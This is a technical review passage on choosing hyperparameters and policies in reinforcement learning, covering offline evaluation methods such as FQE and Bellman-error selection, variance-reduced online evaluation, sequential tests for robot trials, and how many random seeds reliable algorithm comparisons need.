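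Liu, Nagarajan and colleagues propose identifiable Bellman error selection (IBES), which trains a second function to predict the TD error from the state and action. Chance outcomes are unpredictable, so the function can predict only the Bellman violation. Training it is ordinary regression with fixed targets, so the user can set its hyperparameters on held-out data. IBES uses the version of the Bellman equation in which the agent always takes the best next action. A candidate with no Bellman violation is therefore the optimal Q-function, and IBES favours candidates close to it.

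### How well fitted Q-evaluation ranked policies in 2020

Paine, Paduraru and colleagues (2020), in *Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, tested FQE on ten simulated control tasks, some of which involve controlling a robot arm or a humanoid body from camera images. On each task they trained 256 policies with three algorithms. Behaviour cloning copies the logged actions. Critic regularised regression (CRR) also copies them, but gives more weight to those with high estimated values. D4PG trains the policy to choose the action with the highest estimated value, however far it is from anything in the log. The researchers then ran every policy for 100 episodes to find its true value.

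The Q-functions learned during training overestimated returns on every task. By their estimates, D4PG's policies looked the best on the humanoid tasks but were the worst. Re-evaluating the policies with FQE reduced the overestimation and improved the rankings. For behaviour cloning and CRR, the rank correlation between FQE's estimates and true performance was above 0.9 on most tasks, where 1 means a perfect ranking, but it remained low for D4PG on the humanoid tasks. Ranking by average TD error worked poorly.

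Paine and colleagues also measured how much performance is lost by running only the five top-ranked policies and keeping the best. For behaviour cloning and CRR, the loss was often close to zero, so logged data could replace most of the 256 online evaluations.

The difference between algorithms makes sense, because FQE has to extrapolate less when a policy stays close to the logged actions. The candidates were probably also fairly easy to tell apart, since they included learning rates of 0.001 and 0.00001 and networks 64 and 1,024 units wide. The rankings would probably be less accurate for candidates with more similar settings, such as learning rates of 0.0003 and 0.0004.

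### Running the sweep in a learned simulator

FQE evaluates a fixed policy, so it cannot predict how well an agent will learn after deployment. *No More Pesky Hyperparameters* (2022) addresses this by learning a simulator, called a calibration model, from the log. It runs an ordinary sweep in the simulator, then deploys a new agent with the best configuration. The sweep needs no further interaction with the real environment, so it can be as large as the computing budget allows.

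Their preferred model replays pieces of the log. When the agent takes an action, the model finds the three most similar logged steps, picks one at random, with closer ones more likely, and returns that step's reward and next state. The agent therefore visits only states that appear in the log. Similarity depends on how quickly one state leads to another, so two nearby points on opposite sides of a wall count as far apart.

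If the log contains nothing similar, the model ends the episode with the lowest return in the log. Without a penalty like this, an agent might learn to exploit gaps in the log. Rigter (2022), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, describes how policies trained in learned models exploit regions where data is missing and the model is wrong.

Model errors can accumulate because the agent interacts with the model for its entire learning period. Suppose the rewards are exact and lie between 0 and r_max, but the probabilities of the next states are wrong by up to ε in total. Zhao and colleagues prove that over T steps, the chosen configuration can collect less reward than the best one by at most

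εr_maxT²

plus an error from using a limited number of runs. With r_max = 1, ε = 0.001 and T = 15,000, this limit is 225,000, although no agent could collect more than 15,000. To guarantee a loss of less than a tenth of that maximum, ε would have to be below 0.000007.

No realistic model is that accurate, but a sweep only needs to rank good configurations above bad ones, and errors that affect all configurations equally don't change the ranking. Zhao and colleagues tested this on Acrobot and on Puddle World, a navigation task, using logs of 5,000 steps. In both, the nearest-neighbour model led to the same choices as a sweep in the real environment. Measuring one configuration's true performance on Acrobot took 30 runs of 15,000 steps, or 90 times as many steps as the log contained. Even logs of 500 steps were enough. A neural-network simulator often led to poor choices.

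The same logs were much less useful for learning a policy. A frozen policy learned from them generally did worse than an agent that learned online with randomly chosen hyperparameters. The selected hyperparameters still worked after the researchers doubled the length and mass of one of Acrobot's links, because the agent could adapt.

The method failed on Cartpole, the pole-balancing task. A good controller rarely drops the pole, so a simulator built from its log never produced a failure, and nearly every configuration looked excellent. Logs from a random controller worked better because they contained many failures, but they had no examples of long balancing. This is a serious problem in industry, where logs from a well-run plant may contain few of the failures that distinguish good configurations from bad ones.

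### Why selection can be as hard as evaluation

Liu, Nagarajan and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, choosing the best policy is no easier than estimating every policy's return. Their proof turns any selection method into an evaluation method.

If selecting between policies needed only a little data, evaluating a policy would too, because a selection method can be used to estimate a policy's value. Suppose the value is unknown but lies between 0 and 100. Add a first step to the task, at which the agent can either take a fixed reward and stop or continue with the original task. Then use the selection method to choose between a policy that takes the reward and one that continues with the original policy. If the reward is 50 and the method selects the policy that continues, the value is probably above 50, and the next comparison can use 75. Seven comparisons narrow the value down to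 a range of less than 1.

Evaluation is known to need a great deal of data in some environments, so selection does as well. With A actions and H steps per episode, any method that reliably comes within ε of the best candidate needs at least about

A^(H−1)/ε²

episodes in the worst case, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. With two actions and 20 steps, A^(H−1) is already 524,288. The intuition is that the only important reward may come at the end of one exact sequence of actions, which a log is unlikely to contain. Selection can still be easier in particular cases. If all the candidates are equally good, for example, any choice is correct.

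Practical methods therefore depend on assumptions. FQE needs a log that covers what every candidate policy would do, and a function flexible enough to represent their values. IBES needs the log to cover an optimal policy as well, and at least one candidate's Q-function must be close to optimal. Multiplying the optimal Q-function by 100 leaves its choice of actions unchanged but gives it a huge Bellman error, so IBES could select a noisy function on the right scale instead, even with unlimited data.

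When its assumptions hold, selection by Bellman error can need less data than FQE, especially in deterministic environments, where each action has only one outcome and the squared TD error therefore measures the Bellman error directly. In experiments on Cartpole and Acrobot, IBES often did better than FQE when the logs were small. FQE did very well with about 1,000 episodes of varied data, but it sometimes greatly overestimated a bad policy. Using FQE to pick ten policies and IBES to choose among them worked more consistently than either method alone.

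Both methods did much worse on Atari. Liu, Nagarajan and colleagues took a million steps from a DQN agent's training on each of two games, Breakout and Seaquest. They used half of the data to train policies with conservative Q-learning (CQL), a popular offline algorithm, and the other half to choose among them. Neither FQE nor IBES consistently beat a random choice.

This result does not contradict the high correlations that Paine and colleagues found. The Atari policies all came from one algorithm and differed only in training time and one regularisation setting, so they may have been harder to tell apart. The log may also have lacked data on much of what they would do. But real users often face this kind of choice, and the Atari dataset is a standard benchmark that was not designed to make selection difficult.

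### Who tunes the estimator?

FQE is itself a learning algorithm, so someone has to choose its network, learning rate and number of updates. Miyaguchi (2022), in *Hyperparameter Selection Methods for Fitted Q-Evaluation with Error Guarantee*, points out that this creates a second selection problem and sees no reason to expect it to be easier than the first. Paine and colleagues used default settings from an existing implementation of CRR. They found that FQE's rankings were not very sensitive to the number of updates on one group of tasks, but they left the general question open.

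One reply is to choose between estimators with a rule that has no hyperparameters of its own. Miyaguchi's approach uses the fact that each round of FQE is a regression. If two versions of FQE predict the same targets, the noise in those targets is the same for both, so their squared errors can be compared fairly. The method adds up, over all the rounds, how much worse each version does than the best one. Two of Miyaguchi's four methods have no hyperparameters, while the other two require the user to choose a measure of similarity between states. Part of the guaranteed bound on the error shrinks in inverse proportion to the fourth root of the number of logged steps, so halving that part takes 16 times as much data.

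Liu, Zhao and colleagues compare finished Q-functions instead. Their method, LSTD-Tournament, gives candidate Q_i the score

max over k of | average of Q_k(s,a) × [Q_i(s,a) − r − γQ_i(s′, π(s′))] |

and selects the candidate with the lowest score. The bracket is the TD error, and Q_k runs over all the candidates. If Q_i is correct, its TD errors average zero for every state and action, so multiplying them by any other function still gives an average of zero. Because the method averages the errors before removing their sign, chance outcomes cancel.

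In the game above, the correct values have TD errors of +5 and −5 at the start, which cancel, and none elsewhere, so their score is 0. The wrong values have a TD error of −2.5 in the winning position. Multiplying this by the position's correct value of 10 gives −25. A quarter of the logged steps start there, so the average is −6.25 and the score is 6.25. The correct values win the tournament because their score is lower, although the wrong values have the lower squared TD error.

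The guarantee assumes that one candidate is exactly right, and it weakens when the log has poor coverage or two candidates are nearly identical. Liu, Zhao and colleagues tested LSTD-Tournament on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, with logs of 3,200 steps. The candidates were Q-functions from 15 versions of the simulator with different gravity or noise. LSTD-Tournament performed reliably, while methods that sometimes beat it failed badly when the true environment changed. The hardest choices were between simulators that differed by an intermediate amount, because either of two very similar simulators gives a good estimate, and the wrong one is easy to identify when they are very different.

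Van der Laan and colleagues developed pairwise Bellman validation (PBV), which multiplies each candidate's TD errors by the differences between candidates and subtracts a penalty for large differences. Its guarantee holds even when no candidate is exactly right or some are almost identical, but it requires another condition on how the log relates to the target policy. The table shows average errors in the estimated policy value, with the first two columns in units of return. The last column covers 220 combinations of datasets and target policies in the DeepOPE benchmark and gives the error as a fraction of the range between the worst and best policies.

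| Selection method | Hopper | Hopper, poor coverage | DeepOPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| PBV | 1.78 | 5.26 | 0.599 |
| LSTD-Tournament | 2.46 | 6.50 | 0.587 |
| LSTD-Tournament, normalised | 3.09 | 8.04 | 0.597 |
| Squared TD error | 6.75 | 12.02 | 0.733 |

The newer methods clearly improve on squared TD error, but the DeepOPE results are still poor. Anyone who knew the range could keep every error to 0.5 or less by always guessing the midpoint. The selectors may not be the cause, since they could choose only from 60 FQE estimates per case, all of which may have been inaccurate. Errors in value also matter less for ranking if they are similar for every policy.

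These methods reduce the problem of choosing hyperparameters for the selection method itself, but they don't eliminate it. The basic version of PBV has no constants for the user to tune, but someone still has to decide which 60 versions of FQE to train. Another version weights each logged step by how often the target policy would visit that state and action. It needs a less restrictive condition, but it requires another learned function, a cap on that function's values and a temperature that evens out the weights. The best temperature varied between environments, so the user again has hyperparameters to choose.

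### How offline researchers tune in practice

According to Liu, Nagarajan and colleagues, most papers on offline reinforcement learning avoid the selection problem by running the candidate policies in the environment and reporting results for the best settings. The CQL paper, for example, chose the step size this way and built on online algorithms that other people had already tuned in the same environments.

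*RAMBO-RL* (2022), a paper on an offline algorithm that trains policies in a pessimistic learned model, is unusual in reporting results from both online and offline tuning. It describes online evaluation as the most common way to tune algorithms of this type. It also tests an offline rule that favours settings with low, stable Q-values, but online tuning gave better performance. Published scores can therefore overstate what someone with only logged data would achieve. They may also be a poor guide to which algorithm to use, since *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026) points out that hyperparameter selection can change which algorithm wins an offline comparison.

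Some applied work selects policies offline. *Advancing Safe Mechanical Ventilation Using Offline RL With Hybrid Actions* (2025) first keeps the 10% of saved policies that stay closest to the patient data, then chooses the one with the highest FQE estimate. The first step guards against the overestimation that distorted the D4PG rankings. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026), a paper on how long buses should wait at stops, ranks policies by the average value that their own Q-functions assign. This is simpler, but Paine and colleagues found such estimates less reliable than FQE.

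*DT²* (2026), which builds simulators for comparing decisions, uses FQE only to judge which of two policies is better, on the grounds that FQE's biases will tend to cancel. That is reasonable for similar policies, but it would not have helped on the humanoid tasks, where FQE still overestimated D4PG's policies more than the others. The reliability of offline estimates also varies with the method and the goal. *Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (2026) reports that rank correlations between offline estimates and true performance in a toy environment range from about 0 to 1.

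When a little online testing is acceptable, practitioners can train candidate policies on logged data and choose between them using real episodes. *Adaptive Policy Selection and Fine-Tuning under Interaction Budgets for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) starts with policies trained offline under different hyperparameters and allows a fixed number of online interactions for evaluating the policies or training them further. *Active Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) fits a line to each policy's recent scores and continues training the one with the highest plausible forecast. Unlike plain UCB, this rule allows for policies that are still improving. Each score requires running a policy in the environment, so the method saves interaction only if those evaluations are short.

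## The case for making Monte Carlo evaluation cheaper

Estimates from logged data can be badly biased, so most people still want to run the best candidates before trusting them. Some researchers therefore keep online Monte Carlo evaluation, which is unbiased, and try to reach the same accuracy with fewer episodes. They change which actions the agent takes during the test, how they score each episode, or when they stop testing.

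### Why the target policy is not the best one to run

Measuring a policy by running it can waste most of the episodes. Suppose each episode is a single choice, and the target policy π goes left 90% of the time for a return of 1 and right 10% of the time for a return of 10. Its expected return is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.9, and the variance of a single return is 0.9 × 1² + 0.1 × 10² − 1.9² = 7.29 = 2.7². A 95% confidence interval of ±0.1 then takes (1.96 × 2.7/0.1)² ≈ 2,800 episodes. Only about a tenth of them go right, even though going right contributes more than half of the expected return.

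Now let a behaviour policy μ choose the actions, and multiply each return by the importance-sampling ratio π(a)/μ(a). The average is still 1.9, but the variance becomes

Σ π(a)²q(a)²/μ(a) − 1.9²

where q(a) is the return of action a. Only the sum depends on μ. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, it is at least (Σ π(a)|q(a)|)², and it equals this minimum when

μ(a) ∝ π(a)|q(a)|

The best behaviour policy therefore takes an action more often if the target policy takes it often or if its return is large. In the example, the target policy's probability times the return is 0.9 for left and 1.0 for right, so μ goes left 47% of the time and right 53%. The weighted return is 1 × 0.9/0.474 = 1.9 for left and 10 × 0.1/0.526 = 1.9 for right. Both equal the exact answer, so the variance is zero and one episode is enough.

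The variance can reach zero only if all the returns have the same sign. If going right meant a crash with a return of −10, the best μ would reduce the variance from 10.89 to 3.6. That μ would also crash in 53% of the episodes instead of 10%, which could make it unusable on a physical robot.

### Searching for a better behaviour policy

This ideal requires knowing the answer in advance, because turning 0.9 and 1.0 into probabilities means dividing them by their sum, 1.9, which is the number the experiment is meant to estimate. Anyone who knew q(a) for every action could calculate the expected return without running the experiment.

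A rough guess can still help a lot. A behaviour policy that chooses left or right with equal probability gives weighted returns of 1.8 and 2.0, with a variance of 0.01. By the same formula, four episodes would be enough. But a bad guess can make the test much longer. If μ went right only 1% of the time, the variance would be about 97 and the test would take about 37,000 episodes.

*Data-Efficient Policy Evaluation Through Behavior Policy Search* (Hanna, Thomas and colleagues, 2017) proposed improving the behaviour policy during the evaluation. Its algorithm, behaviour policy gradient (BPG), starts by running the target policy. After each batch of episodes, it adjusts the behaviour policy to make the actions in each episode more likely, in proportion to the square of the episode's weighted return. The square is large if the return is large or if the episode is much rarer under the behaviour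 policy than under the target policy. Each weighted return is unbiased, so the episodes used in the search also count towards the final estimate.

In a small grid world, Hanna and colleagues ran BPG for 1,000 updates and then collected 100 more episodes with the final behaviour policy. The mean squared error was lower than with 100 episodes from the target policy, by 85% when the target policy was partly trained and by 31% when it was fully trained. The partly trained policy's returns varied much more, so there was more variance to remove. BPG also reduced the error on two simulated control tasks with continuous actions, clearly on one and slightly on the other.

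BPG has its own step size, and it diverged in the grid world when the step size was too large. It also cannot remove randomness that comes from the environment. For example, Hanna and colleagues describe a version of Mountain Car in which a rare event multiplies the rewards by 1,000. The agent's actions don't affect how often this event happens, so no behaviour policy can reduce the variance it causes.

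In 2022, Zhong and colleagues introduced robust on-policy sampling (ROS), which collects more data on the parts of the problem that are under-represented so far. In the left-or-right example, ten episodes of the target policy have a 35% chance of never going right, in which case the estimate is 1 instead of 1.9. If the first nine episodes all go left, steering the tenth to the right would prevent this error.

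### Episodes with many steps

BPG finds its behaviour policy by trial and error, but Liu and colleagues derive a formula for the best one. They use per-decision importance sampling, which multiplies each reward by the ratios for the actions taken up to that point. Later actions cannot affect an earlier reward, so their ratios would only add noise.

The formula works backwards from the last step of the episode. At each step, the optimal behaviour policy is

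μ\*(a|s) ∝ π(a|s)√u(s,a)

where u(s,a) is the sum of three terms:

- q(s,a)², the square of the expected return after taking action a in state s
- the variance in the value of the next state, which reflects chance in the environment
- the expected variance of the rest of the estimate, assuming that later steps also use μ\*.

At the last step, only the first term remains, which gives the π(a)|q(a)| rule again. Calculating the other two terms requires the next-state probabilities, which are usually unknown.

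Liu and colleagues therefore simplify the problem by choosing the best action probabilities for the current step as if all later steps would follow the target policy. The formula becomes

μ̂(a|s) ∝ π(a|s)√m(s,a)

where m(s,a) is the expected *squared* return from taking action a and then following π. They prove that if m is exact, using this rule at every step never gives a higher variance than running the target policy.

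Squaring matters when returns are random. Suppose the target policy chooses left or right with equal probability. Left always returns 5, and right returns 0 or 10 with equal probability. Both actions have an expected return of 5, but the square root of m is 5 for left and 7.07 for right, so the behaviour policy chooses right 59% of the time. This reduces the variance only from 12.5 to 11.4, because nearly all the noise comes from the environment.

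### Learning the behaviour policy from a log

The simplified rule is useful because m can be learned from logged data without a model of the environment. If r is the next reward and G′ is the rest of the return, then (r + G′)² = r² + 2rG′ + G′². The expected value of G′ is q − r, so the first two terms average 2rq − r², and the third is the squared return from the next step onwards. This means m satisfies an ordinary Bellman equation with 2rq − r² as its reward, and any method that estimates returns from logs can estimate it. The method, called offline data informed (ODI), has four steps:

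1. Estimate q from the log with fitted Q-evaluation (FQE).
2. Replace each logged reward r with 2rq − r².
3. Run FQE again on the altered log to estimate m.
4. Run the behaviour policy μ̂ online and weight its rewards by the importance-sampling ratios.

The log can consist of individual steps collected by unknown policies. Errors in FQE also matter much less here than when FQE supplies the final estimate. They make the behaviour policy less efficient but don't bias the result, because the ratios depend only on action probabilities, which the evaluator knows exactly.

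Liu and colleagues also calculate how much efficiency is lost. If every estimate of m is within a fraction α of the true value, the variance reduction at a single step shrinks by at most

½(1/√(1 − α²) − 1) × Z²

where Z is the average of √m over the target policy's actions. For small errors the factor in front of Z² is about α²/4. In the first example, Z is 1.9. Estimates that are off by as much as 50% would leave a variance of at most 0.28, and the test would take about 110 episodes instead of 2,800.

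Accuracy matters more when there is little variance to remove. If √m typically varies by only 5% of its average between actions, the estimates have to be within about 10% to guarantee that the behaviour policy does no worse than the target policy at that step. Long episodes are also difficult because the ratios multiply. The guarantee on the number of online episodes includes a term that can grow exponentially with episode length.

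### How much online data this saves

Liu and colleagues tested ODI with 30 target policies per environment and 30 runs for each policy. In a grid world with 27,000 states, ODI took 540 steps to match the accuracy that the target policy reached in 1,200, a 55% reduction. Doubling the logged data reduced this to 420 steps. BPG and ROS, which learn only from online data, each took 990 steps.

They also tested ODI on online matching, where a policy assigns limited resources to customers as they arrive. With ten resource types, ten customer types and 30 arrivals, ODI reduced the variance by 49% when there was one unit of each resource and by 42% when there were two. The next table shows how many episodes each method took to match 100 episodes of the target policy on five simulated robots.

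| Task | ODI | BPG | ROS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 81 | 91 | 103 |
| Hopper | 54 | 89 | 100 |
| Inverted double pendulum | 72 | 103 | 99 |
| Inverted pendulum | 35 | 95 | 90 |
| Walker | 70 | 92 | 91 |

ODI therefore saved between 19 and 65 episodes out of 100. But the log for the robot tasks came from 2,000 episodes of slightly randomised versions of the target policy, so the method saves interaction only if such a log already exists. That log alone might also give a fairly good, though possibly biased, estimate.

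The comparison also favours ODI because the researchers tuned its learning rates on the logged data, but ran BPG and ROS with the settings from the papers that introduced them. They saw no clear way to tune those two methods offline. BPG's sensitivity to its step size suggests that it might have done better with tuning.

A behaviour policy can also lose its advantage if the real environment differs from the one it was trained in. Chen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Data-Collection Policy Learning for Low-Variance Online Policy Evaluation*, trained behaviour policies in simulators and then searched for the changes in dynamics that would most increase each method's variance. These changes increased variance more for BPG and ROS than for ordinary Monte Carlo evaluation. The estimates would still be unbiased, but a user could need many more real episodes than they would expect from the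 simulator.

Chen and colleagues train the behaviour policy against an adversary that changes the dynamics to make the variance as high as possible. This method had the smallest increase in variance on randomly generated decision problems and on an inventory problem. It also had the lowest variance when all the methods faced the same altered dynamics. However, Chen and colleagues chose those dynamics to be as bad as possible for ordinary Monte Carlo, which favours the alternatives in the comparison.

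### Evaluating several policies with the same episodes

In a sweep, the researcher has to evaluate many policies, and running each one separately makes the number of episodes grow with the number of policies. Liu, Chen and Zhang (2025), in *Efficient Multi-Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, use a single behaviour policy for all of them. Every episode then counts towards every policy's estimate, with different importance-sampling ratios for each. For K target policies, the behaviour policy that minimises the total variance of a single choice is

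μ(a) ∝ √(π₁(a)²q(a)² + … + π_K(a)²q(a)²)

For episodes with many steps, they replace q(a)² with each policy's own m(s,a), learned from logs as in ODI.

Suppose again that left returns 1 and right returns 10. One target policy goes left 90% of the time and another 80%. The shared behaviour policy goes left 35% of the time and gives variances of about 0.24 and 0.14, compared with 7.29 and 12.96 for running each policy separately. If the second policy goes left only 10% of the time, the shared behaviour policy for this pair gives a variance of 6.4 for both, compared with 7.29 for separate runs. Sharing still helps because each episode is used to evaluate both policies, but it only slightly reduces the variance per episode.

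The experiments evaluated policies from the training of PPO agents, ten at a time. The table shows how many episodes each method needed in total to match ordinary Monte Carlo evaluation with 1,000 episodes, 100 per policy.

| Method | Grid world, 1,000 states | Grid world, 27,000 states |
|---|---|---|
| One shared behaviour policy | 126 | 131 |
| ODI, separately for each policy | 632 | 629 |
| Ordinary Monte Carlo, episodes shared | 1,264 | 1,568 |

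The shared behaviour policy reduced the number of episodes needed by about 87% in the grid worlds and about 90% on simulated robot tasks. If the ten policies had been identical, ODI could have used every episode to evaluate all of them and would have needed only about 63 episodes. Differences between the policies roughly doubled that number.

Simply pooling the episodes from all ten policies was worse than not sharing at all. An episode typical of one policy can be very unlikely under another, which leads to extreme ratios. This could be a problem in a sweep, where a learning rate of 0.001 may produce a very different policy from one of 0.00001. Liu, Chen and Zhang prove that the number of episodes need not grow with the number of policies if the policies are similar enough, and they suggest using logged data to check the similarity before running anything. A researcher could then group similar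 candidates and use a separate behaviour policy for each group.

### Removing luck from the score

Another approach is to run the target policy as usual and correct each return for luck using a control variate, a quantity with a known average that rises and falls with the return. Subtracting its deviation from that average removes noise without changing the expected return.

Hanna and colleagues describe a version called the advantage-sum estimator. It uses an approximate model of the environment to estimate Q̂(s,a), the value of each action, and V̂(s), the average of Q̂ over the policy's actions. The corrected return is

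G − Σ [Q̂(S_t,A_t) − V̂(S_t)]

Each bracket is the estimated effect of taking a particular action rather than sampling one from the policy. Its average is zero even if the model is wrong, as long as the model was not fitted to the same episodes.

In the first example, suppose the model gives the correct value of 1 for left but 8 instead of 10 for right. V̂ is then 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 8 = 1.7. The corrected return is 1 − 1 + 1.7 = 1.7 for left and 10 − 8 + 1.7 = 3.7 for right. The average is still 1.9, but the variance falls from 7.29 to 0.36, so about 140 episodes are enough.

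In card games, the evaluator also knows the probability of each deal and can correct for the luck of the cards. Suppose two poker players have bet everything and shown their cards, and one of them has an 80% chance of winning a pot of 100. That player's expected result is 80. If the player wins, the correction subtracts 20, and if the player loses, it adds 80, so the corrected result is 80 either way.

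DIVAT, a tool from 2006, uses this idea to remove much of the luck of the cards when scoring poker players. That luck can hide a real difference in skill over thousands of hands. A later tool, AIVAT, also corrects for the random choices of any player whose strategy the evaluator knows. Unlike a behaviour policy, these corrections can remove noise from the environment, but they require the probability of each chance event, which a robotics researcher rarely knows.

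BPG and control variates can work together. Hanna and colleagues combined them in a larger grid world with random movement, building a model from the first ten batches and keeping it fixed. With 100 episodes from the final behaviour policy, the mean squared error was 57% lower than with the control variate alone. When they kept updating the model during the search, the combination had no statistically significant advantage.

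### Stopping physical trials early

A person usually has to reset the scene after every trial of a physical robot, so researchers often compare policies with only 10 to 60 trials. Most statistical tests require them to fix this number in advance. If the result is unclear, they cannot simply add trials and test again, because each extra test is another chance to find a difference by luck. If two policies are equally good, testing at the 5% level after each of five equal batches would wrongly find a difference about 14% of the time.

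A sequential test lets the evaluator check the results repeatedly and stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) introduces STEP, a sequential test for trials that end in success or failure. The evaluator first chooses an acceptable error rate and a maximum number of trials. After each pair of trials, the number of successes for each policy determines whether to stop or continue. STEP took up to 32% fewer trials than earlier sequential tests, with the largest reductions in difficult comparisons.

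Success or failure is a crude measure, because a robot that completes 90% of a task gets the same score as one that never moves. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, therefore developed N-SCORE, which accepts any score between 0 and 1. It works like a series of bets that the new policy is better than the old one. The stake starts at 1, and after each pair of trials the test multiplies it by

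1 + ξ(new score − old score)

where ξ, the size of the bet, is between 0 and 1 and depends only on earlier trials. If the new policy is no better, the stake does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The evaluator can therefore check after every trial, stop when the stake reaches 20, and still have an error rate of at most 5%.

With ξ fixed at 0.5, a steady lead of 0.3 would multiply the stake by 1.15 with each pair of trials, bringing it to 20 after 22 pairs. A steady lead of 0.1 would take 62 pairs. Real scores vary, so a test would usually take longer. On data from more than 4,500 physical and 2,000 simulated trials, N-SCORE needed up to 70% fewer trials than fixed-length tests, and up to 50% fewer than sequential tests that use only success or failure. Two closely matched policies would still need many trials.

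Ranking several policies is harder because the number of pairs grows quickly. Seven policies make 21 pairs, so dividing a 10% error rate equally leaves less than 0.5% for each comparison. *AnyRank* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) combines N-SCORE with a rule that, once a pair has a clear winner, passes its share of the error rate to the undecided pairs. It also directs new trials to policies in those pairs. It can use a simulator to set the initial shares, and a poor simulator may waste trials but doesn't invalidate the result.

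AnyRank ranked four policies from RoboArena, a crowd-sourced robot benchmark, with about half as many trials as an equal split. In tests on synthetic data with up to 5,000 trials per policy, it used 37% fewer trials for ten policies but only 8% fewer for five. In a towel-folding experiment, a good simulator reduced the number of trials only from 204 to 195.

After 5,106 trials of seven RoboArena policies, AnyRank could not separate the top five with 90% confidence, as their average scores ranged only from 0.40 to 0.46. The benchmark's own leaderboard method gave a full ranking after 2,450 trials, but by 5,106 trials it had swapped second place with third and fourth with fifth. The leaderboard ranks policies by human preferences rather than average scores, so the two methods could disagree even with unlimited data. That difference does not explain why the leaderboard's own order changed.

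### What cheaper evaluation leaves unchanged

The results on behaviour policies assume a fixed target policy. The policy changes during training, so each saved version would need its own behaviour policy, or at least one shared with other versions. The sweep in the example experiment trains 405 agents and evaluates each one 100 times during training, which makes 40,500 policies. Learning a behaviour policy with ODI would require fitting two Q-functions for each of them. If the simulator is fast, this could take more computation than it saves.

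Even if this were practical, it would reduce only the evaluation steps, which are half of that sweep's 810 million steps. Cutting them by 87%, as in the grid worlds, would leave about 458 million steps in total.

Liu and colleagues' formulas also assume a finite set of actions, because turning the weights into probabilities requires summing them over all actions. Robots usually have continuous controls, so in the robot experiments the researchers divided the first control into discrete choices and treated the others as part of the environment. The behaviour policy could therefore reduce only the randomness in that control. BPG avoids this limit by adjusting the policy's parameters directly.

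Using a separate behaviour policy doesn't help when the only target policy is deterministic. Such a policy takes one action in each state, so π(a|s) is zero for every other action, and the best behaviour policy is the target policy itself. The advantage-sum correction is also zero, since Q̂ and V̂ are equal. Deterministic target policies are common because researchers often switch off exploration in evaluation rollouts. All the noise in their returns comes from the environment, and reducing it requires known chance probabilities or control over the starting conditions. Sequential tests still work, because they don't depend on how the policy chooses its actions.

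Evaluating each policy more precisely also does not reduce the differences between training runs. In the earlier example with five runs and ten episodes per run, removing 90% of the variance between episodes would reduce the standard error only from 11.4 to 9.2. A sequential test could account for differences between runs if every trial used a newly trained agent, but each trial would then require a full training run.

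## How many runs a comparison needs

Only more runs can average out the differences between training runs. Most papers report only a few, and researchers disagree about whether that is enough to rank algorithms.

### Two groups of five runs

Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, raised the problem with a simple experiment. They trained ten agents on HalfCheetah with TRPO, a forerunner of PPO, using the same code and hyperparameters and changing only the random seed. They then split the ten into two groups of five and averaged each group's learning curves. The two averages looked like the results of different algorithms, and a t-test gave a p-value of 0.0016. (The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if there is no true difference.)

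Five runs was normal or even generous at the time. Of seven well-known papers that Henderson and colleagues checked, three used five runs, one used three, and one used between three and nine. The other two reported only their best few runs.

Ten runs can be split into two groups of five in 126 ways, so one striking split shows that this error can happen but not how often. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (*How Many Random Seeds?*, 2018) estimated the frequency from 42 runs of DDPG, an off-policy algorithm for continuous control. They repeatedly drew two groups at random and tested for a difference at the 5% level. With five runs per group, Welch's t-test, which allows the groups to have different variances, found a false difference slightly more than 5% of the time. A bootstrap test, which resamples the observed runs to estimate how much their average could vary, found one about 10% of the time.

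A suitable test on five runs does not produce false differences much more often than it should, but it is much less reliable at detecting real ones.

### Missing a real difference

Colas and colleagues compared two versions of DDPG, one that explores by adding noise to its actions and one that adds it to its network's weights. Over five runs each, the first averaged 3,523 with a standard deviation of 1,341, and the second averaged 4,905 with a standard deviation of 990. Welch's test gave a p-value of 0.1, which is not significant. They calculated that if the true difference was as large as the observed one, the test would miss it 51% of the time with five runs per version and 19% of the time with ten. With ten runs of each, the p-value was 0.0037.

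Those percentages are for a one-sided test, which can detect an advantage in only one direction. By the same formula, a two-sided test would miss the difference about 68% of the time with five runs and 31% with ten.

In general, let σ be the standard deviation between runs and Δ the true difference between two algorithms. To have an 80% chance of detecting Δ with a two-sided test at the 5% level, a researcher needs roughly

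N = 15.7 × σ²/Δ²

runs of each algorithm. Halving the difference quadruples the number of runs. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to improving already trained models with reinforcement learning, applies this formula to a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. Detecting a gain of 5 points takes 16 runs per version, 3 points takes 44, and 2 points takes 99. Many published gains are about 2 points, but almost nobody runs a hundred seeds.

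*A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2019) checked such calculations by simulation. The table shows how often Welch's test detects a true difference when scores are normally distributed.

| Runs per algorithm | Difference of 0.5σ | Difference of 1σ | Difference of 2σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9% | 27% | 77% |
| 10 | 19% | 55% | 99% |
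| 20 | 34% | 86% | over 99% |
| 50 | 69% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 100 | 94% | over 99% | over 99% |

Five runs are enough only when the difference is about twice the run-to-run standard deviation. Real differences can be smaller. In 192 runs each of SAC and TD3 on HalfCheetah, SAC's mean was higher by 0.93 standard deviations. Colas and colleagues estimated that detecting this difference takes 10 to 15 runs, although the formula for normal distributions gives about 19.

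Low power also makes positive results less trustworthy. Suppose 10 of 100 new ideas help and a test detects half of them. At the 5% level, the test will also find a difference for about 4.5 of the 90 that do nothing, so nearly half of its positive results will be false.

The formula requires a value for σ, which must be estimated from earlier runs. A pilot study with five runs can easily underestimate σ by 40%. In one example from Colas and colleagues, this error would lead a researcher to plan 7 runs when 17 are necessary. They recommend at least 20 pilot runs, which is more than most papers use for their final results.

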